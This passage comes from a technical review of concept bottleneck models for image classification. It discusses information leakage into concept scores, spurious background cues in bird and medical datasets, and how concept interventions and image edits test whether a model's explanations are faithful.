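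His main experiment uses CUB with only 22 of the 112 attributes. A *hybrid CBM* passes those 22 scores and 500 unnamed values to a linear head. With the extra loss, the hybrid reached 73.3% task accuracy, versus 47.6% for an independently trained CBM. Concept quality was almost the same (AUC 93.7% for the hybrid and 93.9% for the independent CBM), and the hybrid gained more from interventions. Without the extra loss, large hybrids and some other leaky designs hardly improved when he corrected their concepts.

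He also compared the heads' weights, taking the five inputs with the largest weights for each species in each model. On average, the hybrid and the independent CBM shared 4.3 of the five, close to the 4.5 shared by two independent CBMs trained from different random starts. Without the extra loss, the hybrid shared only 2.0. He concludes that under the usual measures a well-trained leaky model is no less interpretable than one without leakage.

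This is a good argument against the claim that leakage always ruins interventions, but a weaker defence of the explanations. The five largest weights don't show how much the 500 unnamed values contribute together, since many small contributions can outweigh a few large ones. The accuracies suggest that they contribute a lot. The hybrid's accuracy is almost 26 points higher than the independent CBM's, so on at least a quarter of the photographs the hybrid was right and the independent CBM was wrong. For many of those photographs, a list of the named concepts probably leaves out information that decided the answer.

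Espinosa Zarlenga replies that an incomplete concept list makes every explanation partial, even for models without leakage. This is true of explanations of why a bird belongs to a species, but not of explanations of why the model gave its answer. When the true concept values are not enough to identify the bird, a CBM without leakage will often be wrong, but its concept values still fully explain its answer. The hybrid is right more often, but its named concepts explain less of what it does.

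A model can respond well to interventions even if its concept representations carry extra label information. Training a CEM with random interventions prepares it to receive true concept values. Parisini and colleagues found that on CUB and one artificial dataset, this training made the vector for the correct concept value more informative about the label than the vector for the wrong one. Selecting the correct vector then improves the answer partly because it supplies extra label information. They call this *alignment leakage*, and it did not appear on their other three datasets.

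In their medical example, a model recommends cancer treatment from biopsy concepts such as tumour grade, but the right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread. If the model encodes signs of spread in the tumour-grade score, a doctor who corrects the grade may also erase those signs. Localisation would prevent this by keeping the signs in the remainder. The doctor could then correct the grade safely, but would still not know that the recommendation depended on spread.

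It is hard to establish how incomplete real concept lists are. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) reviewed 123 papers on concept-based models, 72 of which used CUB. They note that the common datasets leave it unclear whether the concepts are complete or how noisy their labels are, so they build artificial tasks in which researchers control both. With species-level labels, CUB's full concept list is complete, since Parisini and colleagues trained a head on the true concept values and it identified every bird. Espinosa Zarlenga therefore had to remove concepts to make the list incomplete.

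The two sides have partly different aims. Designers who mainly want accurate answers that a user can correct have good reason to allow benign leakage, but those who promise that the listed concepts account for the answer do not. If the unnamed information sits in a separate channel and the head is linear, the designer can at least report how much of each output came from that channel. The designer can't do this when the extra information is mixed into the concept scores.

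### Interventions on unfamiliar images

Leakage that is harmless on familiar images can be harmful when the images change. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) trained several model designs on clean images, then intervened on the models' concept scores for images with random black and white specks. An expert can still recognise stripes in a speckled picture of a zebra, so the expert's corrections should help.

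Correcting concepts helped a standard CBM. Each correction replaces a score with a constant that doesn't depend on the image, so as the researchers corrected more concepts, the model's accuracy on speckled images approached its accuracy on clean ones. A CEM remained much less accurate on speckled images even after they had corrected every concept. Setting "stripes" to present selects the vector for present stripes, but the network computes that vector from the speckled image, so it carries extra information unlike anything the head was trained on. The researchers call this *leakage poisoning*.

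Their alternative, MixCEM, builds each concept vector from a constant and an image-dependent residual:

cᵢ⁺ = c̄ᵢ⁺ + (1 − H(p̂ᵢ)) rᵢ⁺(x),

and does the same for cᵢ⁻. Here c̄ᵢ⁺ is the same for every image, rᵢ⁺(x) is the residual, and H(p̂ᵢ) is the entropy in bits of the predicted probability that the concept is present. At p̂ = 0.5 the entropy is 1 and the residual disappears. At p̂ = 0.99 about 92% of it remains. MixCEM can therefore use leaked information when the detector is confident and fall back on constants when it is not. A further loss term trains the head to work from the constants and true concept values alone.

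When few concepts were available, MixCEM was much more accurate than a CEM on speckled images after interventions. The researchers reported an improvement of up to about 48% on a set of animal photographs with only a tenth of the usual concepts. Accuracy did not always return to its level on clean images, and the method helps less when an image is too damaged for an expert to recognise the concept.

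MixCEM was also tested on TravelingBirds, a version of CUB in which the background predicts the species during training but not at test time. When the concept list was incomplete and every listed concept was set to its true value, MixCEM was more than ten points more accurate than a CEM variant designed for interventions. Since the listed concepts were all correct, the background could affect the answer only through the extra information in the vectors.

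MixCEM's safeguard depends on the detector being uncertain. Specks make it uncertain, but a forest behind a seabird may not, since forests were common in its training images. If the detector is confident, the residual passes through almost in full. This may be one reason why a probabilistic CBM built on constant vectors did better than MixCEM once the background stopped predicting the species, in the comparison with a complete concept list and no interventions.

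### Leakage and spurious cues

Leakage and reliance on a spurious cue often occur together, and researchers disagree on how to separate them. Makonnen and colleagues call leakage an instance of shortcut learning. Espinosa Zarlenga thinks that equating the two obscures where shortcuts come from, since ordinary networks learn them too. He considers the concern about shortcuts legitimate but does not try to answer it.

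A score leaks when it carries more information than the true concept does, while a cue is spurious when it isn't part of what makes the concept or label true. In the four-species example, the difference between scores of 0.8 and 0.9 might come from the shape of the bill, which is a good way to tell C from D. This would be leakage, but the cue would not be spurious. The explanation would omit the bill, but the model would keep working on new backgrounds.

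A model can also rely on a spurious cue without leakage. If a detector gives "webbed feet" a score of exactly 1 whenever it finds water, and every web-footed bird in the data is on water while no other bird is, the score contains the same information as the true concept. CTL is then zero, even though the detector doesn't use the feet. A head can also rely on an accurately detected "water background" without leakage.

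Leakage carries a spurious cue when the extra information in the scores is about that cue. For example, a detector might score webbed feet at 0.9 when the bird is on water and 0.7 when it is on land. Both scores are on the correct side of 0.5, and the explanation mentions only feet, but the head can use the difference to take the background into account. Correcting the concept list will not reveal this, because no concept on it is wrong. Rounding the scores to 0 or 1 would remove the difference, as would a penalty that pulled both scores to one value.

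A spurious cue can create measurable leakage, but only if it predicts the label better than the concept does. In a balanced version of Waterbirds where the background matches the label 95% of the time, the background provides 0.71 bits about the label. If webbed feet matched the label 90% of the time, they would provide 0.53 bits, and a "webbed feet" detector that responds only to water would have a CTL of 0.18. If webbed feet matched the label 98% of the time, they would provide 0.86 bits and CTL would be zero, even though the detector would still respond only to water.

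## Decisions based on spurious concepts, and accuracy when a correlation breaks

A label head can also rely on a spurious cue that is on the concept list. For example, the detector may score "water background" correctly, and that score may then contribute the most to the head's prediction of "waterbird". The explanation is then faithful, and anyone who reads it can see that the model relies mainly on the background.

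Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, trained post-hoc CBMs on Waterbirds with a concept list that included scenery. The top five concepts for "waterbird" included "harbor" and "lake", and those for "landbird" included "forest" and "tree". A user can spot this reliance on the background without collecting new test images, but only because scenery was on the list. The 112 bird attributes in CUB do not include water or trees, so if a head that uses only those attributes depends on the background, it must do so through scores labeled as bird attributes.

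### Deleting background concepts

The simplest repair is to delete the background concepts from the head. Bénard, Arfib and colleagues (2026), in *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images*, tested this on each of the four Waterbirds groups. Their model replaces the linear head with a sum of curves,

score(y) = b_y + Σⱼ f_{y,j}(ĉⱼ),

where b_y is a constant and each concept has its own learned curve f_{y,j}. A concept can therefore have almost no effect until its score passes some level and a steady effect after that. CLIP supplies the concept scores.

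The model selected ten concepts for each class from 533 candidates, and Bénard and colleagues sorted these by hand. Four, such as "hooked seabird beak" and "gull-like body", described birds. They counted the rest as background: "harbor", "lake", "sea", "tree" and the textures "lacelike", "matted" and "porous". They then kept only one kind of concept, either leaving the rest of the head unchanged or retraining it. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

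| Concepts kept | Head | Landbirds on land | Landbirds on water | Waterbirds on water | Waterbirds on land | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Original | 99.6 | 58.0 | 89.3 | 34.9 | 70.4 |
| Bird only | Not retrained | 100.0 | 97.7 | 36.1 | 11.7 | 61.4 |
| Bird only | Retrained | 98.9 | 68.1 | 82.7 | 41.3 | 72.7 |
| Background only | Not retrained | 99.1 | 45.5 | 89.9 | 22.1 | 64.1 |
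| Background only | Retrained | 99.1 | 47.6 | 90.0 | 23.2 | 65.0 |

Keeping the bird concepts and retraining raised accuracy by about ten and six points in the two mismatched groups, but lowered it by about seven points for waterbirds on water. Keeping only the background concepts lowered accuracy in both mismatched groups and left the matched groups almost unchanged.

Deleting the background concepts without retraining made the model classify most images as landbirds. Accuracy rose to almost 98% for landbirds on water but collapsed for waterbirds on both backgrounds.

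A small example shows why. Suppose a head answers "waterbird" whenever

−3 + 4 × (water background) + 2 × (webbed feet) > 0,

where each concept is 1 if present and 0 if absent. A waterbird on water scores 3, a landbird on water 1, a waterbird on land −1 and a landbird on land −3. The head therefore follows the background in all four groups. If a user deletes the water term, birds with webbed feet score −1 and all others −3, so the head always answers "landbird". Accuracy for landbirds on water jumps from 0% to 100%, and accuracy for waterbirds on water drops from 100% to 0%.

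Webbed feet still separate the two kinds of bird perfectly. But the head learned its constant, −3, when water often added 4 to the sum. Retraining could change the constant to −1, which would make the head right in every group.

Bénard and colleagues likewise conclude that deleting a concept leaves the classifier badly calibrated. In their model, each concept's curve is zero at its lowest score, so deleting "sea" has the same effect as giving every image the lowest "sea" score.

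They also deleted the background concepts from a linear head, and its average accuracy fell to 50%. They describe the result as a trivial predictor with no useful signal left, but they report 100% accuracy for both matched groups and 0% for both mismatched ones, which doesn't fit that description. A head that always gave the same answer would be right about one kind of bird on both backgrounds and wrong about the other kind on both. The reported figures require a head that follows the background perfectly after losing its background concepts. Both patterns average 50%, so the group figures may contain a mistake.

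### Background information in the remaining concepts

The retrained model identified only 41.3% of waterbirds on land, which is worse than guessing. Bénard and colleagues therefore overstate the retraining results when they take them as confirmation that bird concepts are sufficient for robust classification.

Part of the reason is that waterbirds make up less than a quarter of the training images, which makes "landbird" the safer guess. But this can't explain why the model identified 82.7% of waterbirds on water using the same bird concepts. The two groups contain the same kinds of bird, so the scores for the bird concepts must change with the background. For example, CLIP might give "hooked seabird beak" a higher score when the image shows the sea.

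The background concepts' scores also seem to contain some information about the bird, perhaps because "lacelike" and "matted" can describe plumage. A head that used only background information would get nearly every mismatched image wrong, but the background-only head got 47.6% of landbirds on water right. Deleting the concepts named for a cue therefore doesn't remove the information about that cue in other concepts' scores.

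A similar complication affects the same researchers' second experiment, which used MetaShift, a set of photographs in which objects appear alongside different things in training and testing. Most beds appeared with cats in training and with dogs at test time. When the researchers deleted the spurious "cat" concepts from a linear head, its accuracy on beds fell from 78% to 0%, while the model with curves fell only from 87% to 82%. They conclude that the linear head relied entirely on the shortcut. However, the 78% was measured on pictures of beds with dogs, where an accurate "cat" score would have contributed little. The score may also have responded to dogs or bedrooms, or the head may have relied on a baseline "cat" score that every image received.

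### Retraining on reweighted images

Retraining on the same data can bring the cue back. Enouen and Galhotra asked six people to mark the spurious concepts in their models. For the post-hoc CBM, accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group was 25.8% at first, 13.9% after deleting the marked concepts and 33.2% after ordinary retraining. The retrained head gave new weight to "water" and "bamboo", which were not among the original head's top concepts. Most training images still showed waterbirds on water and landbirds on land, so any remaining scenery concept helped predict the label.

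Deletion harmed PIP-Net less. This model's concepts are small image patches that it learns from the training data. Its worst-group accuracy rose from 71.9% to 74.4%. Enouen and Galhotra suggest this is because PIP-Net has 100 to 200 concepts it can use instead, compared with 10 to 30 in the post-hoc CBM.

Their own method, CBDebug, uses the deleted concepts to correct the training data. For each image, it takes the scores v of the unwanted concepts and the label y. It then shuffles the labels to make a second dataset in which v and y are unrelated, and trains a classifier to tell the two datasets apart. If η is the estimated probability that a pair (v, y) came from the shuffled data, the image receives the weight

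u = η / (1 − η).

This weight is the share of images a combination of cue and label would have if the two were unrelated, divided by the share it actually has. Suppose half the images show waterbirds and 95% of each kind of bird appear on the matching background. Waterbirds on water then make up 47.5% of the images, but would make up 25% if bird and background were unrelated, so each of these images gets a weight of 25/47.5 ≈ 0.53. Waterbirds on land make up 2.5%, so each of those images gets a weight of 25/2.5 = 10. After weighting, the background no longer predicts the label.

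CBDebug also blends pictures of unwanted concepts into images with low weights, for example by adding bamboo to a waterbird on water. It raised worst-group accuracy to 51.9% for the post-hoc CBM and 79.4% for PIP-Net. For the post-hoc CBM, using the weights alone gave slightly higher accuracy, at 55.6%, but the standard deviation between sessions was about 15 points with or without blending.

This repair depends on detecting the unwanted concepts accurately. If a "lake" score tracks lakes, the method can use it to identify images that contain the cue, without separate background labels. But a user has no suitable concept to mark if the model instead encodes the lake in its "webbed feet" score.

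### Cutting colour out of a causal graph

De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues (2025), in *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models*, try to keep spurious concepts out of the head from the start. An ordinary head connects every concept to the label. Their model instead follows a graph in which each variable depends only on its direct causes. An algorithm proposes links from patterns in the data, and a language model with access to relevant documents decides the direction of unsettled links and discards those it judges spurious. The model then computes each variable from its causes, or parents, in the graph:

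Vᵢ = Σ_{j ∈ parents(i)} θᵢⱼ(x) Vⱼ.

Another network computes the weights θ from the image x.

The model was tested on coloured handwritten digits, which it had to classify as odd or even. All the odd digits were green in training, but at test time all the even digits were green. The algorithm found a link between colour and parity, and the language model removed it, so colour could no longer affect the answer through the graph.

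Every model, including the causal one, still failed on the test images. Removing the link changes the head, but the detector still receives coloured pixels. No green digit in training was even, so colour helped the detector identify the digit as well as its parity. The detector might therefore report a green 4 as a 9, which the head would correctly classify as odd.

When De Felice and colleagues supplied the true digit, the causal model's accuracy on parity rose to about 90%, the largest improvement of any model. The correction replaced the detector's mistake, and no colour link remained to counteract it. The head of an ordinary CBM still receives the colour after the correction and has learned to associate green with odd digits. Supplying the true colour did not help any model, presumably because the detectors already recognised it.

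The remaining errors may come from the weights θ, which the model still computes from the image after a correction. De Felice and colleagues acknowledge that unfamiliar images can disturb this computation, a problem similar to leakage poisoning.

The 90% shows that the head learned a good rule, but it is not the model's own accuracy on the reversed images. Anyone who can supply the digit already knows whether it is odd, so the correction is more useful for locating the fault in the detector.

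A causal head can still be useful when the detectors work. In an artificial hiring task based on photographs of celebrities, "attractive" influenced "should be hired" only through "qualified". After the researchers set "qualified" by hand, "attractive" had no effect on the causal model's answer. In a linear CBM, "attractive" still had an effect of 21.9%, because the head connects every concept directly to the answer.

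The method also needs the right graph. The link between colour and parity is easy to reject, but other links are harder to judge. On two standard test networks with 17 and 66 true links, the final graphs still had 7 and 22 incorrect links.

### TravelingBirds

The digits experiment raises the question of whether a bottleneck offers any protection when its detectors can see the cue. Koh and colleagues tested this with the TravelingBirds dataset, which they made by cutting the birds out of the CUB photographs and pasting them onto pictures of places. In training, each of the 200 species had its own randomly chosen kind of place. For example, all black-billed cuckoos appeared on forest paths. For the test, they shuffled the pairings, so the cuckoos appeared in coffee shops.

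| Model | Species error, CUB | Species error, TravelingBirds | Concept error, CUB | Concept error, TravelingBirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 17.5% | 62.7% | – | – |
| Joint CBM | 19.9% | 48.2% | 3.1% | 6.9% |
| Sequential CBM | 24.3% | 49.6% | 3.4% | 7.2% |
| Independent CBM | 24.0% | 48.2% | 3.4% | 7.2% |

The standard network was the most accurate model on ordinary photographs and the least accurate on TravelingBirds, where the CBMs' error was 13 to 15 points lower. But the CBMs still misidentified about half the birds there. From ordinary photographs to TravelingBirds, accuracy fell 28 points for the joint CBM and 45 for the standard network. Some of this loss may come from the pasting itself, since the comparison had no test images that kept the original pairing of species and places.

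Koh and colleagues attribute the gain to concepts that many species share. In training, a cuckoo always appears on a forest path, but black wings appear on the backgrounds of every black-winged species. Each attribute on their list belongs to at least ten species, so it appears on at least ten kinds of background, none of which predicts it well.

This weakens the cue without removing it. Each kind of place goes with one species, and each species has one set of attribute labels, so the background still determines all 112 attributes. To use the background, a detector would have to learn a separate collection of unrelated places for each attribute. That is harder than learning one place for each species, but the detectors seem to have partly managed it, since they got an average of about eight attributes wrong per image, up from about four on CUB.

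For the independent CBM, these detector errors must account for the whole loss, because its head learned only from true attributes.

*Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shen, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar drop in accuracy for a linear-head CBM, from 79.8% on CUB to 51.8% on TravelingBirds. Correcting the model's concepts raised its accuracy. With a small set of decision trees in place of the linear head, the model needed only seven rounds of corrections, each covering up to three concepts, to match the accuracy that the linear head reached after thirty.

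Concept sharing offers much less protection on Waterbirds. Because the dataset has only two labels, a concept such as "webbed feet" belongs almost entirely to waterbirds, so it appears with water nearly as often as the label does. Concept sharing offers no protection on the coloured digits, since every 7 in the training data is green.

### Confounded x-rays and skin images

In medical data, the cue may be the hospital that took the image or the patient's age. Yang, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *A Textbook Remedy for Domain Shifts*, built five datasets of chest x-rays and five of skin lesions in which such a factor correlates with the label in training and the correlation is reversed at test time. For example, positive training x-rays might come from one source and negative ones from another, with the sources swapped in the test set. The other factors include sex, race, skin colour and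 whether the patient was standing or lying down.

Their model, KnoBo, takes its concepts from medical literature. GPT-4 reads retrieved articles and writes 150 questions, such as "Is there ground-glass opacity?" The x-ray detectors learn from a separate collection of 377,110 images with clinical reports, and a language model reads the reports to label each concept. Another language model predicts whether each concept should count for or against each diagnosis. Training then adds the penalty

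(1/Nk) Σ |tanh(w) − w₀|,

where N is the number of classes, k the number of concepts, w a weight in the head and w₀ its expected sign, +1 or −1. The penalty discourages the head from using a concept in a medically unexpected direction.

They compared KnoBo with six other models. Two fine-tuned networks of different designs and a linear classifier on frozen features use no concepts. Another network learns from KnoBo's concept data but has no bottleneck. The remaining two are bottleneck models. One is a hybrid post-hoc CBM with KnoBo's concepts and a residual path, and the other, LaBo, selects concepts written by a language model according to how well they work on the training data. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

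| Model | X-rays, same pairing | X-rays, reversed | Skin, same pairing | Skin, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned network (ViT-L/14) | 96.7 | 17.0 | 95.6 | 47.6 |
| Fine-tuned network (DenseNet121) | 93.2 | 20.9 | 90.6 | 50.3 |
| Linear classifier on frozen features | 95.2 | 30.7 | 91.9 | 52.1 |
| Hybrid post-hoc CBM | 95.2 | 30.6 | 92.2 | 52.0 |
| LaBo | 93.5 | 34.8 | 89.9 | 51.4 |
| Concept data, no bottleneck | 86.9 | 55.1 | 88.9 | 59.1 |
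| KnoBo | 89.7 | 58.8 | 86.0 | 70.5 |

KnoBo was clearly the most robust, but the bottleneck explains only part of its advantage. The hybrid had the same concept list and did no better than a linear classifier, probably because its residual path let the confounding factor through. LaBo, which has no residual path but chooses its concepts on confounded images, did little better. On x-rays, the network with concept data but no bottleneck came within four points of KnoBo, so most of the gain there seems to come from learning clinical findings on separate images that lacked the planted link between factor and diagnosis. On skin lesions, KnoBo led that network by eleven points.

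Yang and colleagues also removed parts of KnoBo and measured an overall score that includes ordinary test sets. On x-rays, replacing the trained detectors with CLIP's matching of images to text lowered the score from 73.7% to 69.9%, and removing the penalty on the head lowered it to 71.7%. On skin lesions, the same changes lowered it from 78.2% to 73.4% and 78.1%, respectively. The detectors mattered more than the penalty, especially on skin lesions.

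KnoBo's accuracy on the reversed x-rays is also not high, since guessing would give 50%. When the confounding factor was age, accuracy was 88.8% with the training pairing and 38.8% with the reverse, so the model still relied heavily on age. It may have done so partly through clinical concepts that it detected accurately. For example, a calcified aorta is a real finding but is more common in older patients, so a head trained on this data could use it as a sign of age. A doctor might be slower to question that concept in an explanation than to question "lake" in an explanation of a bird.

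Later medical studies also have mixed results. On skin lesion images with known spurious correlations, Enouen and Galhotra's post-hoc CBM had an AUC of 39.3%, worse than guessing. After a language model marked the spurious concepts, CBDebug raised the AUC to 58.0%, with a standard deviation of about 12 points. *In-hoc Concept Representations to Regularise Deep Learning in Medical Imaging* (2025) uses concepts to guide a network's training without making them a bottleneck, through a penalty that moves the network's internal representation towards clinical concepts or away from spurious ones. This improved performance on versions of Elements with planted correlations and on images of diabetic eye disease, which is further evidence that concept data can help without a bottleneck.

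### Whether bottlenecks make models robust

The usual argument that concept bottlenecks are robust is that they discard details that don't affect any concept. Choi, Raghuram and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Concept Bottleneck for Foundation Models Under Distribution Shifts*, tested this by adding three kinds of bottleneck to frozen pretrained networks. They compared these with a linear classifier on the same features and with the networks' zero-shot predictions, which use only the class names.

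| Changed test data | Three bottlenecks | Linear classifier | Zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, new backgrounds | 32–46% | 54% | 61% |
| MetaShift, new surroundings | 84–91% | 80% | 95% |
| Tissue images, new hospitals | 90–95% | 94% | 85% |
| CIFAR-10 with noise and blur | 81–90% | 84% | 67% |

The bottlenecks were not consistently better or worse than the linear classifier. On Waterbirds, they reached 98% to 99% accuracy on familiar combinations but fell well below both alternatives on unfamiliar ones. On MetaShift, all three bottlenecks beat the linear classifier. On the other two datasets, only some did.

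Choi and colleagues distinguish three causes of failure: concept scores can change when the concepts have not, the head can depend on concepts that no longer predict the label, and the concept list can lack a concept needed to classify the new data. Their remedy, CONDA, adjusts the concept vectors and head on unlabelled test images, then adds new concepts. It raised accuracy on Waterbirds from 32–46% to 61–63%. Its provisional labels come from the linear and zero-shot classifiers, so part of the gain comes from copying models that do not use concepts. Changing a concept vector may also change what its score measures, and readers could not detect this from the accuracy figures.

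For TravelingBirds, Koh and colleagues claimed only that a bottleneck can help when the cue is more closely tied to the label than to the concepts, and said they would not expect this of an arbitrary concept list. The later results fit that claim better than a general one. A designer can check part of the condition before training by counting how often each concept appears with and without a suspected cue. In TravelingBirds, a concept shared by ten equally common species has about 10% of its training images on any one kind of background. In Waterbirds, a concept found only in waterbirds has 95% of its images on water, so training does little to make a detector distinguish the concept from the background.

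## Testing explanations by editing concepts and exchanging model parts

Counting how often a concept appears with a cue only helps a designer who already suspects that cue. An intervention needs no suspicion and no new images. A user changes one concept score, recomputes the label and sees how much the score mattered. If f gives the model's output for one species, the effect of concept j on that output is

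f(ĉ with ĉⱼ = 1) − f(ĉ with ĉⱼ = 0).

Editing a concept score leaves the image and all the other scores the same. Suppose a linear head gives "black wing" a weight of 2 for "crow". Moving the score from 0 to 1 then adds 2 to the output for "crow", whether the detector responds to the wing or to blue sky behind the bird, because the edit overwrites whatever the detector produced. With a linear head, the effect is the weight, so the edit reveals nothing beyond what the weights already show. With a more complicated head, the effect depends on the other scores, so an intervention can be informative.

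Interventions therefore test the use claim, that the head relies on the score, but not the detection claim. Koh and colleagues stress that an intervention changes only the predicted concept, so setting "bone spur" to absent doesn't show which grade the model would give to an x-ray of the same knee without the spur.

### Correcting scores with true values

Koh and colleagues simulated a user who always knows the true concepts. On the knee x-rays, they replaced the predicted concept scores with the true values in a fixed order, chosen on separate validation data. Correcting two of the ten concepts lowered the error in the grade from more than 0.4 to about 0.3.

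The independently trained model was slightly worse than the others before any correction and the best after all ten corrections. Its head was trained on true concept values, so full corrections give it the kind of input it was trained on. The heads of the sequential and joint models were trained on predicted scores, so each correction makes the input less like their training data.

When Koh and colleagues gave the true concepts to a joint model trained with a very low weight on the concept loss (λ = 0.01), its predictions became slightly worse. The model's concept scores had diverged from the concepts they were named after, and its head had learned to make predictions from those scores.

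Replacing the three-layer head with a linear one also made corrections less effective, although accuracy before the corrections was similar. Koh and colleagues could not explain this. One possibility is that a weighted sum cannot reproduce how radiologists combine the features into a grade. Errors in detecting the concepts would hide this limit until the concepts were corrected.

On the birds, they corrected related attributes together, so that one answer about wing colour set all the wing-colour scores. They didn't change a score if the part was out of view. The models needed several such corrections before accuracy rose much, partly because the corrections were made in random order and many were irrelevant to the bird in question. The independent model again gained the most, although the joint model was more accurate before any corrections.

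Koh and colleagues edited the joint model's unbounded scores by replacing them with 5th- and 95th-percentile values, which may partly explain the model's weaker response. Almudévar and colleagues object that when a score also contains other information, no single value means "present".

The percentile rule also affects common and rare attributes differently. The rarest attributes on the list belong to ten of the 200 species, or about 5% of images. If a detector ranks every image with such an attribute above every image without it, the 95th percentile is close to the lowest score of any image that has it, and the head receives that score when a user sets the attribute to "present". For an attribute that half the species share, the same rule gives the head a score higher than those of 90% of the images that have it. Koh and colleagues found that a joint model whose head received probabilities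 instead of raw scores responded better to corrections, though its error without corrections was higher (22.4%, against 19.9%).

Skirzyński and colleagues show more clearly that a model's accuracy can rise while its benefit from corrections falls. In their artificial task, a model sorts drawings of robots into two types by their body parts. Its detector did no better than chance at identifying whether a robot had knees, although knees did matter to the type. When they stopped the head from using "has knees", accuracy rose because the head no longer received a useless score. But correcting every concept then raised accuracy by only 1 to 2 points, compared with about 8 for the unrestricted model, which was more accurate after the corrections.

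### Corrections by people

These simulations assume that users notice every wrong score. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) let people correct the scores themselves. In one study, participants sorted photographs of two sparrow species with the help of a CBM that showed six concepts. In the other, they classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent. The two studies had 705 participants in total, about a quarter of whom could edit the concepts.

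People mostly edited wrong scores, but they left most of the wrong scores unchanged. For the birds, they changed 33% of the wrong scores and 5% of the right ones. For the emails, they changed 22% of the wrong scores and 9% of the right ones. About a third of the people who could edit scores never did.

People were right about the birds 88% of the time when they edited at least one concept and 79% when they edited none. For the emails, the rates were about the same (82% and 83%), perhaps because concepts such as "time pressure" are harder to judge than a striped chest. The participants chose when to edit, so editing may not have caused the higher accuracy for the birds.

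It also matters which concepts a user gets wrong. Skirzyński and colleagues compared corrections from a simulated expert with those from a language model that was shown the robots. Both were right about roughly 80% of the concepts. The expert's corrections recovered 42% of the gain that perfect corrections would bring, while the language model's recovered 11%. The language model did worse because its answers about the knees, which most often needed correction, were guesses.

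### Replacing a score with its own answer

An intervention supplies a concept value and deletes any other information the score contained. Skirzyński and colleagues separated these two effects with a placebo. They rounded the model's own prediction to "present" or "absent" and inserted the result, so the stated concepts did not change. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on the robots they intervened on.

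| Model | Concepts | Model's own answers | True values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CBM | Those in the true rule | 0.0 | +25.4 |
| CEM | Those in the true rule | −16.4 | +18.0 |
| Label-free CBM | Labelled by CLIP | −11.3 | −14.7 |
| Label-free CBM | Written by a language model | −7.8 | −7.8 |

Correcting concepts to their true values helped the label-free models no more than the placebo did. Skirzyński and colleagues conclude that these models depend on leaked information, which any intervention destroys. The placebo also greatly reduced the CEM's performance, but true values more than made up for the loss, so ordinary corrections alone would have hidden its leakage.

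They found a similar contrast on photographs. On skin lesions, correcting all seven concepts raised the accuracy of a CBM trained on clinicians' labels from 69.0% to 83.8%. A label-free CBM fell from 69.7% to about 60% when they corrected only a few concepts, and reached 68.8% when they corrected all seven. On 25 of the CUB bird species, full correction lowered the label-free model's accuracy from 84.8% to 44.5% and raised the other model's from 39.6% to 70.6%, though these figures come from a single training run. Choosing between the bird models by task accuracy before correction would therefore favor the label-free one, even though a user cannot safely correct its concepts.

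Setting concept scores to deliberately wrong values is another useful check. Corrections can only slightly improve a model that already gets most concepts right, but errors should make its predictions much worse if its head relies on the scores. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) applies both kinds of edit because a model that bypasses its bottleneck should respond less to either. Models that scored higher on the paper's measure of bottleneck integrity improved more with correct values and worsened more with wrong ones. This is good evidence about whether the head uses the concept scores, but a detector could still be responding to the sky instead of the concept it is meant to detect.

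### Training a model to respond

Espinosa Zarlenga describes a model's response to interventions as an operational test of whether it uses concepts correctly. One of his experiments shows that the test requires little of the detector. He took an ordinary network with no bottleneck or concept loss and picked one unit in its second-to-last layer for each of 22 bird attributes. During training he repeatedly overwrote these units with the true attribute values and penalised wrong species predictions.

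The network's accuracy then rose when he supplied true attributes at test time. The units had partly learned to track the attributes on their own, with an average AUC of 80.8%, well below the 93.9% of his independently trained CBM. Training on overwritten values teaches a network how to use a true attribute when someone supplies it, but the same unit may contain something else when no one does.

### Changing the concept in the image

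To test the detection claim, an analyst has to change the bird. The analyst makes a second image x′ that differs from x only in the colour of the wing, runs both through the model, and compares the concept scores as well as the labels. Skirzyński and colleagues call this kind of edit "manipulation", to distinguish it from a user's correction of a score. With a linear head, the change in the output is

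f(g(x′)) − f(g(x)) = Σⱼ wⱼ (gⱼ(x′) − gⱼ(x)).

The two kinds of edit give different results for the crow with a weight of 2 on "black wing". The table assumes that no other score changes.

| Edit | Detector that responds to the wing | Detector that responds to blue sky |
|---|---|---|
| Set the score from 1 to 0 | Output falls by 2 | Output falls by 2 |
| Repaint the wing white | Score falls by 1, output by 2 | No change |
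| Replace the blue sky with leaves | No change | Score falls by 1, output by 2 |

Tracking both the concept scores and the label can also show when information about one concept reaches the head through another concept's score. If repainting the wing leaves "black wing" at 1 but lowers "black back", and the output falls, then the head was getting information about the wing through the "black back" score. Editing the "black wing" score would not reveal this.

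Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define the quantity for any classifier. The effect of a concept C on the output f(I) for an image I is

CaCE = E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)],

where "do" means that someone sets the concept and leaves everything else alone, instead of selecting images that happen to contain it. They illustrate the difference with pictures of a single bar, which a network has to classify as horizontal or vertical. In the training data, 90% of horizontal bars were red and 90% of vertical ones green. The network nevertheless learned to ignore colour, and recolouring a bar didn't change its answer, so the effect of colour was zero. TCAV, the test based on concept activation vectors, gave colour the highest possible importance, 1.0. The correlation in the data had misled the explanation method although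 it had not misled the network.

Because CaCE is an average, a value of zero can also mean that a concept raises the output on some images and lowers it equally on others. Looking at the individual pairs avoids this problem.

### The difficulty of making clean pairs

Recolouring a bar is easy because a program draws it, but editing a concept in a photograph is much harder. Some concepts cannot change alone. For example, a wing that becomes white also stops being black. For other concepts, it is hard to say what should stay fixed, as in Goyal and colleagues' example of replacing a male doctor in a photograph with a female doctor in the same clothes and position.

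They made such pairs with a generative model, which they acknowledge can learn the same correlations as the classifier. If cars and bicycles usually appear together in its training data, the model may also draw a car whenever it is asked for a bicycle. The test would then attribute the car's effect to the bicycle.

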